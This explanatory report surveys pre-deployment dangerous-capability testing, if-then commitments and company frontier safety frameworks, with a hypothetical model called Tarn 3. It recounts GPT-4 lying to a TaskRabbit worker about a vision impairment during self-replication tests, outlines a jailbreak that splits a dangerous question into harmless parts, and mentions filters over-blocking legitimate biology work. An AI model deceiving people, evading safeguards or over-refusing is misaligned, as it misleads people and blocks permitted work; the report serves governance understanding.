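# Pre-deployment dangerous-capability testing as the shared model of frontier AI oversight

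## What are dangerous-capability tests and if-then commitments?

Pre-deployment dangerous-capability testing means checking, before a company releases a powerful AI model, whether the model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The company compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. It can release a model that falls below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but it should hold back a model that reaches the threshold until stronger protections are ready. Since 2023, the leading AI developers, government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, and the European Union's AI Office have all come to rely on some version of this check. People still disagree about how much to rely on it.

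### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can draft letters, repair software and answer questions about chemistry, while older AI programs mostly did a single job. The frontier moves, so a model that counted in 2023 may be ordinary now. Regulators want something they can measure, so they have used the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for large-scale danger, in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, points out that both figures are only proxies for capability. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the guidance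 that goes with the Act, was written on the assumption that it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model may fail when a tester types in a bare question and succeed when the tester supplies tools, worked examples and more computing time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities in this way. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

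*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Their three most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research is a concern because a model that could do the work of expert AI researchers might lead to every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone had planned for.

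A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. In biology, according to the text that METR reproduces, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The word "meaningful" is vague, as is typical of these thresholds. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, but most companies describe their thresholds in words, and Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear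 power.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Some limit what users can do with it, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering certain questions or answers, and checking who may open an account. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who obtains them can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing. Even without the weights, users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model by wording a request in a way that gets it to break its own rules.

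An if-then commitment combines these pieces. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, gave the usual formula in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He added that if the mitigations are late, the developer delays release or further development until they are in place. Companies publish these commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which also set out their tests and who makes the decisions. A regulator could impose the same rule by law.

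Karnofsky called X a tripwire, and his worked example shows how precisely it has to be defined. The example concerns a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers run easier ones. Developers can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the tripwire is near, instead of waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

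Conditional commitments are also politically attractive because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can sign the same one. The sceptics expect to do little beyond the testing. But Karnofsky himself wrote that the conditional form does not suit every risk. It fits harms that people can foresee and prevent. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to watch and react.

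### Four questions a tester can ask

The word "evaluation" covers more than tests of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, applies it to tests of safety-relevant "capabilities or behaviors" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It helps to separate four questions, using a model that is good at programming as an example.

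A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. To test hacking, for example, the tester builds an isolated copy of a bank's network, gives the model hacking tools, bypasses its refusals and sees how far it can break in.

Propensity is how a model behaves when it is free to act, as distinct from what it is able to do. To test it, a tester might give the model routine maintenance work that involves coming across a locked folder, without asking it to break in. The model may stop and ask for permission, or it may force the lock. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment in these terms, as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value.

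Red-teaming, as security specialists call it, tests whether the safeguards hold. The tester plays a criminal and tries to talk the finished product, with its filters in place, into helping with a robbery.

Laboratory tests cannot settle what will happen when people use the model. That depends on whether real thieves adopt it, whether the bank's security staff gain more from it than the thieves do, and what goes wrong that nobody foresaw. The evidence comes from monitoring after release.

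A model's behavior doesn't necessarily follow from its capability, since a very able model may behave impeccably and a mediocre one may be reckless. Safeguards are a separate question too, because filters that work well on a company's website protect nobody once a thief has copied the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes how the Forum's members test for dangerous abilities, makes much the same distinctions. It covers capability and expressly leaves out safeguard testing, alignment (whether models pursue what people intend) and monitoring for harm after release.

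The shared model of oversight is based mainly on the capability question. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds. The EU's Code tells developers to set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" and lets them add propensities. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, likewise refers to thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

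Testing capabilities first makes sense. If a model truly cannot plan a break-in, its inclinations and the strength of its filters hardly matter for that particular harm, as long as the model doesn't change. If it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Safeguard testing is therefore part of the shared model of oversight, but it comes second, and only when the first tests find a dangerous capability.

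Propensity and real-world use also influence the decision, but less than capabilities do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU Code, developers looking for sources of risk must consider propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities. Researchers also treat these subjects as related. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that scientists from 11 countries discussed, puts "dangerous capability and propensity assessment" under one heading and devotes a whole chapter to monitoring systems after deployment.

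### Where the test falls in a model's life

Developers train a model in two main steps. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and rewards, typically alternating between training and testing. Testing too early can be uninformative, because a half-finished model may not yet be able to demonstrate what it has learned.

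The next step is often internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments before any customer sees it. The developer may give outside testers access at the same time or afterwards. At release, the company usually keeps the weights and sells access through a website or a programming interface, with the model built into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat window, filters and web access. Some developers publish the weights instead, and they cannot take them back.

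After releasing a model, developers continue to train it, connect it to new tools and write software that lets it carry out longer tasks. The model people use in June may therefore be more capable than the version tested in January.

The main test usually falls between the end of training and release, but METR found that companies typically also plan evaluations during training and after deployment, and that eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a model's development. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company used to require tests every three months and lengthened the interval to six in October 2024. The public sees the results at launch, in the "system card" that developers now commonly publish with a new model. The results bear most obviously on whether to release the model and with what protections.

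### Who does the testing

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of the testing themselves, set their own thresholds and decide what to do about the results. They revise their frameworks often. Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and by July it had reached version 3.4, so older descriptions of it can mislead.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models and researches better ways to test them. Its American counterpart, CAISI, succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, though the older initials are still used. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and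 focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The EU AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or recall them began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Independent testers work alongside these bodies. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives the EU AI Office technical help. Apollo Research, founded in London, is best known for studying whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

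### One rule applied to one model

Suppose a company called Tarn has finished training a model called Tarn 3. Under the company's framework, if a model at least doubles the rate at which people without laboratory training complete a set of difficult biology procedures, then Tarn will not release it until two conditions are met. Outside red-teamers must have spent two weeks trying and failing to get weapons advice out of it, and its weights must be protected by security that a criminal gang could not break.

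Tarn recruits forty volunteers and has them work with a harmless microbe. Half of them have the internet. The other half have the internet and Tarn 3, with its refusals switched off. Three of the twenty with only the internet finish the procedures, against seven of the twenty who also had the model. That is more than double, but with so few people it could easily be luck, and Tarn's biologists argue about it for a week. The framework settles the matter, because it counts a threshold as reached whenever the company cannot rule it out. (Real developers meet the same doubt: in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release.)

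So the "then" half applies. The weights are already secure enough, but on the fourth day a red-teamer gets past the filters by splitting one dangerous question into several that look harmless. Tarn postpones the launch, retrains the filters and invites the red team back, which this time fails to get past them in two weeks of trying. Tarn 3 goes on sale five weeks late, though Tarn's own engineers have been using it since before the volunteers arrived.

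## How did developers and governments come to share this model?

At the start of 2023, no AI company had published a rule like the one Tarn followed. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had, and officials in California, New York and the European Union had written versions of it into their own rules. The rule started with a small group of researchers who worked for the developers or advised them, and governments then pressed companies outside that group to adopt it.

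### The people who wrote it

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it brought in more than fifty outside experts to look for dangers. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team, ARC Evals, became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help.

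The testers tried pieces of that problem. They had the model run a phishing attack on a particular person, set up another language model on a new server, hide its traces, and hire people online for small jobs. In one trial the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Even so, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the whole task. But ARC's testers could not give the model extra training for it, and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the things that had held the earlier ones back. OpenAI had not published any rule for what it would do if ARC had found the opposite. (ARC tested Anthropic's model Claude as well, and put out a note on both sets of tests on March 17, 2023, which METR still lists among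 its research.)

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out how tests of this kind could guide decisions. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper named nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to break out of the computers a model runs on. As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. It recommended that developers delay training, pause it or restrict the release if they got worrying results.

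Their plan was broader than what most companies later adopted. They wanted developers to test a model's propensity to cause harm as well as its capability, to keep testing after release, and to let in outside auditors. They left out "structural" risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with politics, the economy and society, because testing a model reveals less about those.

Anthropic published the first company policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general proposal, but Anthropic had drawn on ARC Evals' work. It wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were already developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The ARC Evals proposal, now known as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and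 Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano had also co-written the 21-author paper published in May. Shared authorship is the best-documented explanation for how the model spread, because the people involved recorded it in their acknowledgements.

Under the ARC Evals proposal, a developer should state its limits (the test results that would mean it is unsafe to continue), the protections it needs, how it will catch early warnings, what it will do if it passes a limit before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping its commitments. In the proposal's example on biological weapons, a developer that could not stop users from getting weapons help from a model would have to refrain from deploying it, even to its own staff.

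Anthropic turned the scheme into a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic had developed those tasks in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, so an ability ARC had tested GPT-4 for in early 2023 could now move a model to a higher level under a company's policy. Anthropic did not define every level in advance. It promised to define ASL-4 before first training an ASL-3 model, and described the method as "building the airplane while flying it".

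### Why people who disagreed could sign it

In 2023 some people wanted a moratorium on AI development and others thought it was far too early to worry. ARC Evals chose the conditional form with both groups in mind.

The same feature made if-then commitments useful in legislatures. In the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on AI catastrophes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, opponents called for "evidence-based" policy. Many of them meant that there should be no policy until someone could show evidence of harm. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, responded that if-then commitments were already evidence-based. Until a model triggers a commitment, a company only has to write a plan and keep testing.

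Delaying the burden appealed to companies too. When Anthropic announced its policy, it assured customers that nothing would change in how they used Claude, and compared the scheme to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that had to solve a safety problem before training their next model would have a commercial reason to solve it.

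Dangerous-capability testing gave officials something they could check, unlike a principle such as "develop AI responsibly." The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one.

This model depends on the quality of the tests. ARC Evals included the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" and warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. The British officials thought it unlikely that any fixed set of tests would reliably detect every risk. The agreement was therefore weaker than it looked, because a supporter of a moratorium and a sceptic could accept the same conditional statement and still disagree about whether a given test result met the condition.

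Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, gave his account of the policies' original aims in February 2026. One was to put pressure on the companies. A developer that has said a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections will probably work hard to have them ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. Another was to create a testbed for regulation, since lawmakers would find it easier to require a precaution that the big developers had already taken. Voluntary practice would be the legal minimum if political will was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. He also hoped the policies would build common knowledge about AI risk by tying tests to specific ways harm could occur.

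Karnofsky says that a long voluntary pause in AI development, without regulation, was not a core goal. The documents of 2023 partly support him. ARC Evals suggested that developers leave themselves room to keep going in some scenarios if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as they told their staff, their board and the government that their work was no longer safe. But Anthropic's first policy committed the company, in bold type, to pause whenever its ability to build outpaced its ability to meet its own safety procedures. Readers had good reason to take that as a promise, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. He also led the 2026 rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, so his account is partly a defence of that decision.

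### From company policy to summit pledge

British ministers took up the idea almost at once. ARC Evals pointed out in September 2023 that Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, had already spoken about responsible scaling. Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November, and asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. The government published its *Emerging processes* paper on October 27 to help readers judge those policies. The paper covers nine practices, six of which many leading companies had already committed to in July 2023. The government put "responsible capability scaling", which was not among the six, at the top of the list. It was in substance an if-then commitment, including the readiness to pause.

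The government mandated none of this, but six companies published policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament added a seventh, Inflection. Anthropic, which had published its own policy five weeks earlier, wrote in its submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was "heartened" that the government was advocating such policies. The idea had passed from advisers to Anthropic to the government, and by 2024 a think tank was assessing Anthropic against the government's guidance. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* praised the company's policy as a first step and listed the British practices on which it fell short.

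OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework on May 17, 2024. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic credits its policy with getting both rivals to write theirs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the story, and the frameworks may be similar for another reason. METR's *Published company policies* includes example frameworks that METR drafted itself and an offer to help developers who are considering a policy, so two companies with similar documents may have had the same adviser.

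Google DeepMind's wording suggests that government texts mattered as well. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework, it said it was following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British government's phrase and not Anthropic's. The term also appears in the first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the February 2025 edition, written after companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish "safety frameworks", the company attributed the same ideas to a conversation about "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". By the September 2025 edition, the phrase was "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", and "Safety and Security" is the title of the matching chapter in the EU's Code of Practice. All three editions begin with nearly the same step, identifying the capability levels at which a model without extra protections becomes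 dangerous. The changes in wording suggest which readers the company had in mind, though they prove little about how it behaves.

Sixteen companies turned the idea into a pledge at the Seoul summit by agreeing to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on May 21. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risks below them, the companies would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

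A footnote to the Seoul text allowed companies to base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, so the text did not commit them to capability testing. Most companies chose capabilities, probably in part because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds before they signed. At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for the point at which "model capabilities" could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

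The deadline seems to have prompted more companies to publish policies. In August 2024, METR found that three of the sixteen signatories had released detailed policies. That November, the UK government arranged a conference in San Francisco to help developers carry out their commitments. On February 8, 2025, two days before the French summit opened, METR listed policies from at least eight companies, including newcomers such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of all the frameworks in 2025. Some of the later ones may owe more to approaching European law than to Seoul, but it is hard to explain why so many appeared around February without the pledge.

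Companies did less to keep other promises. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published frameworks. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, all original signatories, were missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

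### Into law

Governments could leave the commitments voluntary, write the thresholds themselves, or require each company to write its own rules and then hold it to them. Transformer favoured the last option, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to set specific thresholds in law, but that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises.

SB 1047 had taken that approach, and so did its successor, California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frontier AI frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's Code also define their own risk tiers, but must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

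Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. METR, which advises the EU AI Office, prints passages from the EU's Code and SB 53 beside matching passages from company policies, and the resemblance is plain. But Anthropic's first policy also drew on "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, and a California state senator had discussed responsible scaling in a press release before ARC Evals published its proposal. It is more accurate to say that officials and companies drafted alongside each other than that legislators copied a finished industry model.

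Once the rule is law, a company can no longer revise all of it at will. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so those duties did not change when the company loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026.

### How alike the frameworks are

The fullest comparison is METR's *Common Elements*, whose latest edition, of December 2025, covers all twelve published frameworks. METR looked for nine elements.

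| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability (internal or outside oversight) | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
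| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The elements that every company includes would appear in almost any corporate safety policy. Fewer companies include the parts that give an if-then commitment its force: a defined threshold, a serious attempt to find out whether the model has reached it, and a promise to stop. Six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause commitment, so Anthropic's entries in the two rows on halting are out of date.

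The frameworks also differ in the harms they cover. Meta's addresses cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. Cohere's is rather different in kind, because it concentrates on risks in particular uses and lists malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

Even when companies watch for the same harm, they use different baselines and thresholds. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with, for example, a scientific or technical education. A model reaches Magic's threshold if a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent with its help. One model could plausibly reach Microsoft's threshold but not Magic's.

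*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a comparison by Oxford researchers, who found much the same pattern of a shared outline with differing terms and detail. They also noticed that the frameworks generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management. One would expect this omission if the companies had worked mainly from each other's documents and from the same few advisers.

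## How does a test result become a release decision?

Companies that set capability thresholds word them differently, but they follow much the same steps from a trained model to a release decision. They describe the harm they fear, choose a measurable task as a proxy for it, try to get the model's best possible performance on that task, and then decide what the score means. Interpreting the score involves more judgement than the word "threshold" suggests.

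### From a feared harm to a score

The process begins with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and how the AI would help. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make an existing type of weapon. In the other, a team with money and training uses the model in place of the rare expertise needed to invent a new type.

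The threat model determines which abilities are worth testing. A novice is likely to fail at the laboratory bench, so the tester wants to know whether the AI model can explain why a culture died. A well-funded team of biologists can keep its own cultures alive but may lack the judgement to tell a promising design from a hopeless one, so the tester wants to know whether the model can supply that judgement. A model could be excellent at troubleshooting and poor at judging designs, so a company that tests only one of these abilities learns little about the other.

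Next the company sets the level of ability that would make the threat serious. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if automation plausibly doubles the rate at which AI improves, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

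The tests are only proxies, like the harmless microbe that Tarn's volunteers worked with, so their scores never measure the threat exactly. Anthropic's first policy named the tasks that would decide one threshold, but the company now writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and concedes that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

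The next step is elicitation, in which testers remove the model's refusals, give it tools and let it try more than once. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is useful to anyone who can recognise the right answer. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had omitted either repeated attempts, a technique called best-of-N, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

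Testers also need something to compare the score with. They can compare the model with an expert, to see whether it does a specialist's work, or compare people who have the model with people who don't, to see what it adds. The date of the baseline matters too. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons allows a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a company instead compared each new model with its rivals' latest, the measured uplift could stay near zero while all the models became more dangerous together. Anthropic permits an argument of that kind, which it calls marginal risk analysis. But if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report.

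Finally, the company needs a safety margin, because developers keep improving their models between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model below the threshold should still be below it after a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic said its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used past observations and rough predictions. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, with alert levels that a model should reach before it reaches the real threshold.

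### What the different tests measure

Question sets are the cheapest tests. Specialists write questions with known answers, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and a computer can mark thousands of responses overnight. The scores are easy to compare across models. They show what a model knows and how well it reasons on paper, but not whether a person could act on its answers or whether the model could complete a two-day task. Question sets also lose their value once models have seen the questions in training or answer nearly all of them correctly.

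In a long agent task, the tester gives the model a computer, some software and a goal, and leaves it to work. One of METR's tasks, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Tasks like this show whether a model can plan, recover from mistakes and keep going. They don't include physical work or a human accomplice who could help the model when it gets stuck.

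Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without building harder ones. METR noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem. Drawing partly on other evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

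Expert red-teaming can test capability as well as safeguards. In a capability test, a virologist or a professional hacker spends hours or days questioning a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and judges whether the help would matter to someone trying to do harm. An expert can follow up on a half-right answer and notice a dangerous idea that no one thought to put in a question set. The result depends heavily on which expert the company hired and how long they had, and another team can't easily reproduce it. An expert may also misjudge what a novice would find useful.

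Only an uplift trial directly measures what people achieve with the model. Tarn's experiment was one, but its sample of forty volunteers was small, a usual weakness of these trials. They are also slow and expensive, and the company may have a newer model by the time one ends. Paid volunteers following a harmless protocol may behave differently from a determined group with a year to work.

Developers and outside testers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on its earlier research and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. The reasoning in such an assessment is independent, but the data are much less so because the developer supplies much of them.

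### Reached, not reached, or impossible to rule out

A company can conclude that a model has reached a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said the evidence on Astra was inconclusive. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations.

A company that treats "cannot rule out" as "reached" loses money when its tests are inconclusive, which gives it a reason to build better ones. A company that treats it as "not reached" benefits from having weak tests.

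In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

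Some thresholds depend on more than a single model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the current AI-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress. That seems right, but outsiders cannot check a forecast as they might check a test, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them.

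### Why testers need results before and after safeguards

In October 2024 Anthropic described the protections it planned for models that reached some of its thresholds. Separate AI models called classifiers would read each request, and the answer as the main model wrote it, updating their score so they could intervene immediately. Slower systems would review the conversation later, with a cheap model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one examining what it found. Staff would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, and vetted customers could apply for looser limits.

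The same model can therefore be released as two products with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

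A test without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone the safeguards don't stop, such as a thief who has copied the weights, a dishonest employee or a user with a working jailbreak. A test with safeguards estimates how much of that ability an ordinary customer can reach, and how much effort it takes to get the rest. If Anthropic tested only Fable, it might conclude that a model that won't discuss dangerous viruses knows nothing about them. Someone who read only the Mythos results might wrongly assume that any customer could get the same help.

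The two results can also change independently. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, because the filters had stopped too much legitimate work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A change to the filters alone would not change the result of a capability test, yet ordinary users could get far more biology help from the product than they could a week earlier.

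Safeguards also need testing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. This improves testing, but the goal only compares the system with bounty hunters, and a system that finds more jailbreaks than they do may still miss one that a patient attacker finds.

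### How three companies' frameworks compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition compared | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 |
| Risk categories | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
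| Lower threshold in biology | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls, bug bounties and security for weights; broader protections for novel weapons | Safeguards before release at High; during development too at Critical | A safety case before release, and security for weights that rises with the threshold |
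| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal corporate governance body |

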